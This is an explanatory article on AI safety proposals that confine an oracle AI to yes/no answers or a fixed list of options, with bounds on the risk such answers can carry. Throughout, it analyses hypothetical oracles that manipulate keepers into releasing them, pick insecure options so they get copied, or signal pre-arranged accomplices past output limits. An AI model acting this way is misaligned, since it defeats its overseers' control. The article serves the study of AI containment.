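# Restricting an oracle AI to a few bits or a fixed list of answers

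## What does it mean to restrict an oracle AI to a few bits or a fixed list of answers?

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that can affect the world only through its answers to questions. It has no robot arms, bank account or internet connection, and people decide what to do with its answers. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep powerful AI systems from doing harm, have long discussed oracles as a cautious way to get work out of a system that may be far cleverer than its users. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to the LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI*. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, point out that the word also has a weaker sense, in which it means a component that a larger program queries for one kind of task, such as algebra. The safety proposals concern the stronger sense, a general and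 perhaps superintelligent system that only answers questions.

Some of these proposals go further and restrict the oracle's answer to a yes or no, a few characters, or one choice from a list that people wrote beforehand. Proponents hope that an answer this small has no room for a persuasive text or a hidden plan.

### What a perfect box leaves open

Confinement means keeping a system from affecting anything outside except through one chosen output channel. It is also called boxing or containment, and Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in guidelines for building such software, list all three words as keywords for the same problem. Confinement can include as many physical barriers as the builders want. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the main early paper on oracles, describes a metal cage that blocks radio signals, surrounded by explosives and then a concrete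 bunker. It recommends simple precautions over sophisticated ones, because an AI might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock but cannot break down a wall without limbs.

Even if all of this works, the oracle still affects the world, though only through its answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) starts from this problem. People act on the answers they read, and a sufficiently skilled oracle could choose its answers for their effects. It might persuade its keepers to give it more control, hand over brilliant technology with a flaw that nobody can detect, or give economic advice so good that a society comes to depend on the oracle and no longer dares to switch it off.

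The usual evidence for the first of these dangers is a set of role-playing games. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI in typed conversations with people who stood to win ten dollars if they kept him in. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reports that three of the five let him out. Five games with ten dollars at stake are thin evidence, and Armstrong describes such experiments as informal. They do show that an ordinary human intelligence can sometimes get out by argument alone, but not how long the argument has to be, which is what matters for a limit on answers.

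The companion paper gives three reasons to think oracles are still worth the trouble. First, a good box at least removes the physical ways of escaping, and a system with access to a factory would have a great many of those. Second, libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to build different values into an AI that acts on its own, but they could all accept roughly the same description of a safe oracle, one that stays in the box and answers accurately. So an oracle looks easier to specify, provided that somebody can deal with the answers. Third, nobody has to rely on the box alone, because the oracle's keepers can add further controls once it is inside, such as a limit on its answers.

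### Counting answers in bits

A bit is the information in one choice between two possibilities. If an oracle can give m different answers, one answer carries at most log2(m) bits, where log2(m) is the number of times one must double 1 to reach m. A yes/no answer therefore carries at most one bit, a choice among 32 options at most five, and a choice among a million options at most a little under 20. Most of the proposal's appeal comes from this slow growth, because a list can be long enough to be useful while each answer carries far less information than a page of prose could. Even a 100-character message made up of letters and spaces can carry about 475 bits.

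A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information on average, and less if the reader thinks one answer is more likely. If she thinks a yes is 90% likely, the answer carries about 0.47 bits on average. A safety limit still has to use the maximum, because nobody can be sure what the oracle is using its choice of answer for.

The versions of the proposal differ in what they hold fixed.

| Version | Example | Possible answers | Most bits | What the users limit |
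|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Will this alloy crack under load? | 2 | 1 | Length and content |
| Short free text | Any ten letters or digits | About 8 × 10^17 | About 60 | Length only |
| Human-written options | One of 1,000 research proposals | 1,000 | Just under 10 | Content and number of choices |
| A single number | A probability to three decimal places | 1,001 | Just under 10 | Kind of content, and length if they cap the digits |

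In the third row, a long answer can carry few bits. Each of the thousand proposals might run to a hundred pages, but people wrote them, and the oracle contributes fewer than ten bits by choosing one. A cap on length rules out long arguments but allows any short sentence the oracle composes, including one that nobody thought of when setting the cap. Armstrong observes that such a cap is also wasteful, because most short strings are gibberish that could never answer a question. A fixed set of permitted answers, which he writes as L, excludes the gibberish. This set is the answer list, and its size is the m in log2(m).

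Requiring an oracle to answer with a single number limits how much information it can send only if the number of digits is capped. Without a cap, an oracle asked for a probability could return 144 decimal places, enough to encode any of those 100-character messages. The numeric format by itself only keeps an unsuspecting reader from taking the answer as prose.

### From a throttle to an answer list

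The idea entered the literature as one of many precautions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed a range of methods for controlling an AI that acts only by answering questions. The companion paper restates the recommendation to limit the oracle's output, which it classes as capability control, meaning limits on what the system can do rather than on its goals. An oracle that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" (about 1.6 bits) would need much longer to manipulate its users successfully.

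Restricting an oracle's answers can keep it safe for longer, but not forever. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out that every further question gives the oracle another opportunity to pass part of a secret message. Richer answers, such as the first three significant figures of a probability, raise the risk per answer but may save some follow-up questions. However strict the limit, the oracle can still use the plain content of its answers to push human development in a direction it prefers. The paper offers less hope of limiting what the oracle learns, because a superintelligence could infer a great deal from the question itself, and its users could not tell how much they had given away. They should therefore assume that it knows a lot about them, even if it can only answer in a few bits.

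Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, reached the same idea through computer security. In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), he took up the philosopher David Chalmers's problem of how to study a superintelligence without letting anything leak out of its enclosure, and defined the AI confinement problem. He then proposed a protocol for safer contact with the confined system, built on "safe questions" whose permitted answers can be limited to a single bit. He meant the protocol only to delay the harm while people got some benefit. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he calls long-term secure confinement unlikely and hopes only to give researchers a little more time.

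By 2017, restricting an oracle to yes/no answers had become a standard proposal. Sarma and Hay list it alongside physical security, simulated worlds and resetting the oracle after each question. But the idea lacked an explanation of why an oracle limited this way would give good answers rather than merely harmless ones. The companion paper had offered little hope that further study of capability control would help, and had presented work on the system's motivation as more promising. Armstrong's 2017 paper, which he revised in 2018 with O'Rorke as co-author, combined the two approaches. It limits the oracle's possible answers, then examines how an oracle motivated by reward would choose among them.

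### The escape model

Armstrong imagines a user, Alice, and an oracle in a box that it cannot break out of by itself. Alice sends a question and decides how to reward the reply. An episode runs from the question to the reward. The oracle replies once per episode and cares only about its reward in that episode. One of the texts it could write is an argument, A, that would convince Alice to open the box. If she opens it, the oracle receives the maximal reward. The model assumes this without explanation, but a plausible reason is that an escaped oracle could take control of its own reward.

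Suppose the oracle can reply in free text. Alice asks which of thirty companies' shares will do best this year and scores the reply between 0 and 1. Because the future is uncertain, the best possible tip might earn 0.8 on average, while sending A earns 1. An oracle that maximizes its reward compares its possible outputs and sends A, even if it has no malice. Alice can't fix this by scoring tips more cleverly, because no honest answer to an uncertain question can be expected to earn more than the maximum.

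Now she replaces the blank page with an answer list of thirty company names. A is not on it. Every output that remains leaves the box shut, so the outputs differ only in what they earn as answers, and the oracle does best by naming the company it expects to score highest. The restriction has removed the one option that paid better than answering. (The name it picks may still move the share price. In *Contest*, a forum post of 2019 that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles, Armstrong grants that such an answer is a self-confirming prediction, one that comes nearer to true because somebody announced it. He relies on the shortness of the list to keep the harm small.)

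Armstrong also wants a version in which Alice is protected by the shortness of the list, rather than by its contents as she has been so far, so he recasts persuasion as a cryptography problem. He replaces the argument with a secret key, K. An eavesdropper, Eve, sees every message that Alice receives, and the oracle gets its maximal reward if Eve learns K. Eve can be thought of as Alice after she has heard the argument. Since the oracle and Eve might use the company names as a code, even innocent wording could help reveal the key, and only the limit on the number of possible answers protects Alice. If K has six binary digits, there are 64 possible keys. A single answer from a list of 32 could at best cut Eve's candidates from 64 to two, and in the model that gains the oracle nothing, because Eve has to be almost certain of the key. In general, the list must be much smaller than the number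 of possible keys.

Much depends on that last assumption. A key is worthless until it is complete, or nearly so, but a hint might be enough to persuade a reader who was already half inclined to open the box, and people do act on guesses. The cryptographic version has a clear threshold, below which the oracle can achieve nothing and above which it may achieve everything, but there is no strong reason to think that real persuasion has one. Armstrong's own doubts are about where the threshold lies, since Alice does not know the length of K. K could be very short if the box has a flaw that a short output can exploit, or huge if the oracle must win over a crowd of sceptical outsiders who each hold a veto.

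Armstrong also assumes the worst about the oracle's power: it is arbitrarily superintelligent, it has the goal of escaping, and it can find an argument that works on Alice. This is less a forecast than a way to deal with uncertainty. Nobody knows how powerful AI systems could become, or when, or whether it is right to treat them as agents with goals of their own. It is also unclear how easily answers can manipulate people and what precautions users would take. A design that is safe in the worst case does not depend on settling these questions. Armstrong applies the same reasoning to weaker systems, and counts existing news aggregators that feed readers their own opinions as weak manipulative oracles.

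But the model is pessimistic only about the oracle's ability, and its assumptions about motivation and the box are rather optimistic. It assumes that an oracle with unlimited cunning cares only about the reward of the current episode. Armstrong accepts that if this assumption fails entirely, there is no safety left, because oracles could leak the key bit by bit over many answers. The model also assumes that the box is perfect. Someone who doubts the proposal has more reason to question these two assumptions than to dispute how clever the oracle might be, since the model already assumes unlimited cunning.

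The same paper also proposes the counterfactual oracle, which can give answers of any length but is rewarded only when nobody reads them. At random and with low probability, a mechanism erases the answer before anybody can read it. An automatic system then compares the stored answer with what later happened and rewards the oracle accordingly. If Alice does read an answer, the episode is already over and the reward is zero, so the oracle gains nothing by persuading her. The drawback is that the oracle predicts a world in which nobody saw its prediction, which may differ from the world Alice is in once she has read it. An oracle limited to a list of answers predicts the world Alice will actually live in, but it can tell her only things that somebody has already written down.

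## Why should fewer possible answers make an oracle safer?

Another argument for short lists is simpler than the cryptographic one. It compares the oracle with a roll of dice, and it does not assume that persuasion has a threshold.

Suppose Alice's oracle must choose from a list of m answers, and somebody secretly replaces it with a machine that picks one at random. Alice acts on the machine's answer as she would on the oracle's. One time in m, the machine picks the answer a hostile oracle would have picked, and the same consequences follow. A hostile oracle is therefore at most m times as dangerous as the random machine.

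### The m-fold bound

Let p_i be the probability that answer i, once given, leads to disaster. If Alice drew an answer at random and acted on it as if the oracle had given it, her chance of disaster would be the average of these numbers:

r = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_m) / m

This is the random-answer risk. A hostile oracle can do no worse than give the answer with the largest p_i. Since no probability is negative, the largest cannot exceed the sum of them all, and the sum is m times the average. Hence:

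chance of disaster with a hostile oracle ≤ m × r

Each extra bit of answer doubles m and so doubles the bound.

| Bits | Possible answers | Bound if r is one in a million | Bound if r is one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0002% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0032% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 1,024 | About 0.1% | No guarantee |
| 15 | 32,768 | About 3.3% | No guarantee |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

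"No guarantee" means that m × r is more than 1, which doesn't limit the risk because no probability can exceed 1. Alice can also start from the risk she will tolerate and work out how many possible answers to allow. If she will tolerate a 1% chance of disaster and the risk from a random answer is one in a million, she can allow 10,000 answers, or about 13 bits. If a random answer were ten times safer, she could allow about 3.3 more bits.

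The formula does not depend on how intelligent the oracle is. Suppose answer 7 is deadly today, answer 12 will be deadly tomorrow, and only the oracle can tell which is deadly when. An oracle that switches between them does more harm than one that always gives the same answer. But the dice also pick the deadly answer one time in m on each day, so the factor is still m.

A hostile oracle reaches the bound when only one answer is dangerous. If one of 1,000 research proposals has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in disaster and the rest are harmless, r is one in a million, and the hostile choice is exactly 1,000 times worse than a random one. If every proposal carries the same one-in-a-million risk, the hostile choice is no worse than a random one.

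The sum of the answers' risks matters, not the number of answers. Adding a harmless option to the list raises the number of answers, m, and lowers the risk of a random answer, r, but leaves their product unchanged. Long lists are dangerous because each added answer usually brings some risk of its own. Someone who can vet the options may therefore allow quite a lot of them, but nobody can vet every possible free-text answer, so only the number of answers can be limited. With free text, a low r can be very misleading. Almost all 100-character strings are gibberish, so a random one is harmless for practical purposes. But if just one of those 27^100 strings would certainly persuade Alice to open the box, r is 1/27^100 and m × r is 1.

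### What the bound takes for granted

People must fix the list before the oracle acts, and without its help. If the oracle helped write the options, it could fill all 32 places with bad ones. The inequality would still be true, but Alice's estimate of r would apply to a different list with fewer bad options. She also has to count silence as an answer, so an oracle that can say yes, say no or fail to reply has three possible answers and a factor of three.

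The bound also assumes that the answer is the oracle's only channel. If Alice reads a yes or no and can also tell which of 1,000 moments it arrived at, the oracle has 2,000 possible signals, about 11 bits, and the bound is 2,000r instead of the 2r she expected. The formula also covers only a single question, and the bound grows when Alice asks more.

This helps only if the random-answer risk is low, which depends on the question. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, a version of the paper behind the escape model, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) say a bare yes or no is highly unlikely to get an oracle released. That seems right, but an answer can cause other disasters. Suppose Alice asks whether an experiment with a dangerous virus can safely move to an ordinary laboratory. The true answer is no, and a yes would have a 10% chance of causing an outbreak. Even though the answer is only one bit, the risk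 of an outbreak is 5% if a coin toss decides it and 10% if a hostile oracle does. If she had asked which of two approved bridge designs would be cheaper to paint, either answer would have been fine.

Alice's trust in the oracle is also part of the risk. She might ignore a coin flip that came up "move the virus", but she would follow the same advice from an oracle with a good record. The definition therefore assumes that she acts on the random answer as if the oracle had given it.

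Trials could hardly establish that r is as low as one in a million, since it would take about three million random answers without a disaster to support that figure with 95% confidence. People would instead have to argue from what the options say and what they would do with each. Estimating r this way is still far easier than predicting what a superintelligence might do, because it involves only random answers and how people act on them.

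### A choice between two databases

The pseudonymous writer Gwern disputed this assumption in a forum debate with Simon Fischer, who had proposed a way to filter an untrusted oracle's answers. Fischer reasoned that dangerous answers must be rare among the satisfactory ones, because a plan to take over the world is very hard to devise. Gwern replied that an oracle does not need such a plan, because computer systems are normally insecure and an oracle can escape through a security hole that nobody bothered to close.

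In Gwern's example, users ask an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. The plan needs a database, which could be either of two respectable products, MongoDB or PostgreSQL. Gwern says MongoDB shipped with default usernames and passwords, and the users forget to change them. Strangers find the exposed files, copy the oracle and strip out its safety training. This would not have happened with PostgreSQL. An oracle that can misuse only this one binary choice picks MongoDB every time, and the users see only true and sensible reasons for preferring it. Control over this one bit raises the chance of a leak from the 50% of a coin flip to near certainty.

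The example is consistent with the bound. MongoDB has a p of about 1 and PostgreSQL a p of about 0, so r is one half, m is two, and the hostile oracle reaches the maximum risk the bound allows, m × r = 1. In general, a hostile oracle's choice can add at most (m − 1) × r to the risk of a random answer. For a single bit, that is one in a million if a random answer has a one-in-a-million risk, and fifty percentage points in this example. Gwern disputes the assumption that plans for ambitious projects can have a low random-answer risk.

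Fischer conceded that his method suits only goals that most satisfactory answers would reach without letting the oracle out, and he thought the same of every method that holds a system back from optimizing fully. But he thought removing the hostile chooser would be a great gain, because the users would then face only accidents and human hackers. They could keep the oracle's computer off the internet and carry out the cancer plan on another machine. Gwern doubted that they would, given how readily people have connected language models to the internet. Fischer agreed that his proposal would not prevent this.

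Another participant made a more technical objection, which Fischer accepted. Gwern's oracle decides which detail of the plan its one bit will settle, and it chooses the detail that matters most. An oracle that must pick one of two complete plans can't do this, because both might use MongoDB, or neither. If half of all satisfactory plans would leak the oracle and the list holds two plans drawn at random, there is a 75% chance that at least one leaks, so the hostile oracle succeeds 75% of the time instead of always. With ten plans on the list, it succeeds 99.9% of the time. If only one plan in a thousand leaks, it succeeds about 0.2% of the time with two plans and about 1% with ten. The objection is therefore correct, but a fixed list gives little protection when most of the possible plans are insecure. Gwern's argument is strongest against long, open-ended plans with many places for a mistake,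 and rather weak against a choice among a few options that people understand.

### The same inequality in quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reached the same inequality from a different problem. A system that looks for the highest-scoring action may well find one that scores highly only because the people who wrote the scoring rule forgot something. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's *Quantilizers*, gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and draws one at random from the top fraction q of that distribution, so with q at 0.1 it draws from the top tenth.

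A quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q, which makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so it is also at most 1/q times what it was. The limit is ten times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. Nobody has to know how harmful each action is, as long as no harm is negative. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that guarantee this limit.

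Setting q = 1/m gives the bound on the oracle. A hostile oracle always gives the answer it prefers, while a random draw gives that answer with probability 1/m, so the oracle gives it m times as often. The same proof applies to any expected damage as well as to the probability of disaster.

A quantilizer has to limit itself by doing its own sampling, so its builders need to know that it does. An answer list constrains an oracle from outside, regardless of what happens inside the oracle.

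Restricting an oracle to a few bits can give much the same result as using a quantilizer. People could draw 1,000 complete plans from a trusted distribution, perhaps plans by human experts, and let the oracle pick one with ten bits. The best of 1,000 random draws lies on average at about the top 0.1% of the distribution, so an honest oracle would do about as well as a 0.001-quantilizer. A hostile one would be at most 1,000 times as dangerous as a random plan from the same distribution. More generally, a perfect optimizer with n bits of output performs about as well as a quantilizer with q = 2^−n, give or take a constant number of bits, provided that short outputs can describe a rich enough range of plans. Anyone who finds quantilizers promising therefore has a reason to take answer lists seriously.

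Quantilizers also have the same weakness as the oracle. They depend heavily on the trusted distribution, as MIRI acknowledges, and they behave poorly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to turn out very well or very badly. Gwern's users were in the last of these situations, since people do leave default passwords in place, and a distribution of human-like plans would include that habit. The LessWrong wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build, whereas an answer list is easy to build.

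### Can one bit have more than one bit of effect?

The m-fold bound limits the probability of a disaster but not its size. One might hope that a one-bit answer could have only a small effect, and a theorem seems to support this hope.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, studied how far a controller can reduce the entropy of a system. Entropy here is the average number of bits needed to specify which state the system is in, so a controller that forces the system into one known state brings its entropy down to zero. They compared a controller that observes the system before acting with a blind one that cannot. Their result is:

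entropy reduction ≤ best blind reduction + information gathered

Each bit of information thus allows at most one bit of extra control. The paper's simplest example is a system whose state is a single digit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a controller that can leave the digit alone or flip it. A controller that can't see the digit can't reduce the uncertainty, because an unknown digit is just as uncertain after a flip. A controller that sees the digit can flip every 1 and always end with 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy. If Alice knows nothing about the system except an oracle's answer, she is in the controller's position, and a list of m possible answers gives her at most log2(m) bits of information.

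The forum post *Proof Explained* shows why the theorem holds. On the occasions when the observing controller chose one particular action, it behaved just like a blind controller that always takes that action, so it cannot have reduced the entropy by more than the best blind controller could. The same is true of every other action, and therefore of their average. The observing controller's only advantage is that it sorted the occasions into groups beforehand, and this sorting is worth exactly as many bits as its actions share with the state of the system.

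The "best blind reduction" is the most that a blind controller could reduce entropy from *any* starting distribution, including one in which it already knows the state. *Proof Explained* gives a rule that shows why the starting distribution matters. The system's state is a string of five binary digits. If the controller names the string correctly, the system moves to 00000. Otherwise, it jumps at random to one of the other 31 strings. Suppose the system is equally likely to start in either of two strings. A controller that learns which one from a single bit always moves the system to 00000, leaving zero entropy. A blind controller has to guess and is wrong half the time, leaving about 3.5 bits of entropy. From the same starting distribution, the single bit therefore added about 3.5 bits of control.

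Even without the catch, the theorem would be a poor safety guarantee, because a world that is certain to end in catastrophe has very low entropy. Touchette and Lloyd themselves say that control takes more than limiting entropy.

In 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth addressed effects more directly by asking how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock. He conjectured at most one. To measure optimization, he imagined giving a system a random goal, written as a long string of coin tosses, and counting how many bits of that goal an onlooker could read off from the outcome. In his opening example, the outcome is 0 if the action matches a hidden digit and 1 if it does not. The system has no control over the outcome unless it can see the digit, which gives it one bit of control, as conjectured.

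The discussion soon produced counterexamples, and Wentworth accepted that the conjecture was false. In one, a channel carries a million-bit message only if the sender supplies the right 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess succeeds about once in 2^50 attempts and so conveys about a billionth of a bit on average, but knowing the 50-bit password raises that to a million bits. In another, a message gets through only if its last digit matches one hidden digit, and a single bit of observation roughly doubles what the sender can convey.

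Some readers thought the lock example was a cheat, because somebody has to have built the lock. One of them worked through a model with reversible laws of physics and still found no limit on what a bit can release. But the system also has to know how the lock works, and a full description of that knowledge takes more bits than the system gains. This explains where the power comes from, but the effect is just as large. Bank accounts and weapons do have locks that a short code can open.

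There is no conflict with the m-fold bound, because the bound counts something else. It compares chances of success.

| Example | Bits learned | Effect without and with them | Chance of success without and with them | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a hidden digit | 1 | 0 bits, then 1 bit | 1/2, then 1 | 2 |
| Five-digit strings, two possible starts | 1 | 3.5 bits of final entropy, then 0 | 1/2, then 1 | 2 |
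| Million-bit message, last digit must match | 1 | About 500,000 bits, then 999,999 | 1/2, then 1 | 2 |
| Million-bit message behind a password | 50 | A billionth of a bit, then a million bits | 1/2^50, then 1 | 2^50 |

The effects vary enormously, but the factor in the last column is always 2 raised to the number of bits learned, which is the m in the oracle's bound. Someone without the information who guessed it would be right one time in m.

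So a yes or no can trigger an event of any size if people have already made that event depend on the answer. But one bit can make the event at most twice as likely as a coin flip would. Alice's best protection is to check what she has connected to the answer before she asks, and to consider whether she would let a coin decide it. The same arithmetic applies to good outcomes. The right catalyst made it possible to produce ammonia on an industrial scale, for fertilizer and explosives. An oracle could identify one catalyst among 1,000 candidates with fewer than ten bits, and a random draw would have found it one time in 1,000.

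## How many bits are enough to cause harm?

An oracle AI can cause harm in three ways. It can write text that persuades readers or tells them how to do something dangerous, give a wrong answer to a high-stakes question, or send a signal to someone who already knows what it means. People who propose short answers usually want to prevent harmful text, which requires a longer answer, but a wrong answer or a signal needs very few bits.

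### The shortest harmful message

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a rule for users who want an oracle to write its own messages instead of choosing from options the users wrote. The users estimate the length of the shortest message that could cause harm and allow only messages shorter than that. For example, if it took at least 300 characters to persuade Alice to open the box, no message within a 200-character limit could persuade her.

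The difficulty is in estimating how many bits are enough to cause harm, and the paper doesn't give an estimate. It supposes that users are confident that messages of up to 5 bits are safe, but only to set up an example. It also notes that users who are unsure of the figure may have to accept a much smaller list of answers than they would like.

Nobody has a good figure for the length of the shortest harmful message because evidence can easily lower the estimate but can hardly ever raise it. A single harmful 1,000-bit message would show that the shortest has at most 1,000 bits. Showing that it has more than 20 bits would require establishing that none of the roughly one million 20-bit messages does any harm. A reader who spent ten seconds on each would need about 2,800 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work. At 30 bits, a thousand readers would need the same time. At 100 bits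 there are about 10^30 messages, far more than people could ever read. Even a complete inspection would only show that the messages did no harm to those particular readers, who knew they were taking part in a test.

The figure also depends on what the reader already knows and wants. Persuasion takes more text because it has to change the reader's mind. Instructions can be much shorter, because someone who wants to do harm may lack only one fact. Suppose a gang is looking for a witness in hiding. About 42 bits can identify any ten-metre square on the Earth's surface, and if the gang knows that she lives in a city with a million homes, 20 bits are enough to identify hers. The code to her front door might take another 13. None of this would look dangerous to someone checking for manipulation.

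### How much text fits into a given number of bits

To compare a limit in bits with real messages, we need to know how many bits a character of English takes. There are two answers, which differ by a factor of almost five.

If the oracle writes its message using 26 letters and a space, each character takes about 4.75 bits, so a 100-character message takes about 475 bits. But nearly all strings of that length are gibberish. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated how much information real English text carries by having people guess each character from the ones before it. The easier a character is to guess, the less information it carries. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) gives his estimate as between 0.6 and 1.0 bits per character.

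*Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) points out that developers essentially train language models to do well at Shannon's guessing game. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average of 2.56 nats, or about 3.7 bits, per token. A token is the chunk of text that a model predicts in one step, typically three or four characters, so this is between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character, which agrees with Shannon's figure of about one.

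There are therefore only about 2^100 sensible English messages of 100 characters, compared with 2^475 possible strings of that length. Someone who numbered these messages could send any of them in 100 bits. This lower rate applies whenever the receiver has the numbering or a program that does the same job, and a careful designer should assume the receiver has one or the other.

| Bits | Possible answers | Spelled out in letters and spaces | At one bit per character | Roughly what that can say |
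|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Nothing | 1 character | Yes or no |
| 5 | 32 | 1 letter | 5 characters | One short, common word |
| 20 | About a million | 4 letters | 20 characters | Three or four words |
| 100 | About 10^30 | 21 characters | 100 characters | One sentence |
| 8,000 | About 10^2,408 | 1,700 characters | 8,000 characters | An essay of some 1,300 words |

The figures in the fourth column are averages over long texts, so they overestimate how much text fits in a short message, where the first words have no context to make them predictable. They may underestimate how much fits in a long one. Shannon thought that context beyond about 100 characters did not make the next character easier to guess, but *Large language models and the entropy of English* finds structure over much longer stretches, and finds that a model can predict many characters almost with certainty. At 0.6 bits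 per character, 8,000 bits would hold over 13,000 characters.

A 5-bit limit therefore rules out persuasive prose, because nobody can make an argument in one word, but an 8,000-bit limit plainly does not. There are now some measurements of how persuasion depends on length for messages between a few words and a few paragraphs.

### What the persuasion experiments measured

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in Britain each talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a given stance on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group who had no such conversation.

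Some participants read a fixed 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was more persuasive, by 2.9 points (41%) when GPT-4o wrote both and by 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the message alone moved opinion by about seven points, even though the model had no chance to answer objections. At six characters per word and one bit per character, 200 words of English contain about 1,200 bits.

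In the same experiments, the most persuasive of eight strategies was to tell the model to supply facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. This correlation rests on a handful of strategies, and its margin of error runs from almost no correlation to an almost perfect one, so it shouldn't be used to calculate the effect of a single sentence. But it fits the idea that persuasion takes many words. Telling the model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. This is mildly reassuring for users who fear that an oracle could find the few words that work on them in particular, although a much cleverer system might make better use of the same information.

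A later set of experiments came closer to testing a limit on output. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The strongest humans were competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. They chose the issues, had paid time for research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters, and the gap was 4.1 points after the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them.

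The models' replies were also longer and faster, averaging 294 words and appearing in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. So Hackenburg and colleagues added a condition in which the model had to write about 51 words per reply and wait about as long as a human would. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7.

It is tempting to take this as a success for limits on output, and in a contest between AI and human persuaders it is one. For an oracle, though, the comparison with debaters matters less than the effect on the reader. The coached debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, so the restricted model did about as well, while the unrestricted one managed nearly 14. Conversations in both conditions ran to about six and a half exchanges. The restricted model thus wrote around 330 words in all, the unrestricted one around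 1,900. With a sixth of the text it kept about 70% of the effect. If persuasion falls off this slowly, a cap on length has to be very tight before it does much good. (The researchers slowed the model down and shortened its replies at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the loss came from length alone.)

None of these experiments tested an answer of a few bits. The shortest texts given by design were a 200-word message and, in conversations, replies of about 50 words, or roughly 300 bits per reply. The outcome was also mild. Moving a paid volunteer a few points on a question of British policy is far less than persuading a forewarned keeper to release an AI, although the 2026 experiments did include real behaviour, with the AI raising more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. The persuaders were existing language models, some of which the researchers had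 trained specially to persuade, while the worst case in the escape model is a superintelligence. The test subjects were probably easier to persuade than an oracle's keepers would be, but the persuaders were certainly weaker than the oracle might be, and there is no good way to tell which difference is larger.

The experiments show that an answer of about a thousand bits can be measurably persuasive, even when a 2025 language model writes it.

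### A wrong answer when much depends on it

A wrong answer can cause harm without persuading anybody, because the reader asked in order to act on the reply. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as the flare of rocket engines.

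The part of the warning that mattered was one bit, attack or no attack, and it was wrong. It is hard to know how close it came to starting a war, since the Soviet leadership might well have waited for confirmation from ground radar. But the danger came from the missiles that the Soviet Union stood ready to launch in reply, and didn't depend on the length of the message or on any malice behind it. The m-fold bound is not reassuring in such a case, because it limits the risk only relative to a random answer, and a random answer would itself have been too dangerous.

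Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm also suggest that a shorter answer is not always safer. He thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so the reported number helped him recognize the error. A system restricted to "yes" or "no" would have kept that number from him. An oracle's users face the same trade-off, because each detail they forbid is one less thing they could check. For questions of this kind, it is better to connect fewer systems to the answer, or to require a second source before anybody acts, than to limit the number of bits. Petrov in effect used a second source when he noticed that the ground radars showed nothing.

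### Signals that someone arranged beforehand

On the evening of 5 June 1944, the BBC's French service read out a line by the poet Paul Verlaine. Most listeners took it for ordinary verse, but a network of the French resistance recognized it as an order to start sabotaging the railways, because the invasion of Normandy was about to begin. The line had some forty characters, but the network needed to know only whether the BBC had broadcast it, which is one bit.

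The orders were much longer than one bit, but the resistance had already received them by other means. If an accomplice holds 32 numbered plans, 5 bits are enough to tell him which one to carry out. If he has only one plan and is waiting for a signal to start, a single "yes" is enough. Engineers in computer security have to decide how short a leaked message they can tolerate, and they have a rule for such cases called the small message criterion.

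The oracle's accomplice could be a disloyal employee or another AI system that sees the published answers. An oracle that has only ever given one-bit answers would find it hard to arrange a code with an accomplice, but it could have done so before the restriction began, during its training or in an earlier, less restricted version of the product. An outsider can also write the code book without contacting the oracle. For instance, he could announce that he will release his stolen copy of the oracle on the day the original first answers "no" to some public question, and the oracle would only have to hear about the announcement.

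Limiting answer size does not protect against an accomplice who needs only to know when to act, unless users also control who sees the answers and what the oracle could say in the past. Armstrong's cryptographic model does not cover this case, because in it the accomplice, Eve, must still get the key through the answers.

### Could a kilobyte take over the world?

Simon Fischer's post *How to safely use an optimizer*, which Gwern criticized, describes a scheme in which users accept an oracle's answer only if it passes certain tests. A commenter noticed that the oracle could still choose whether to answer each question, which conveys one bit per question. He asked, "Can you conquer the world in one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less?" and answered, "Maybe."

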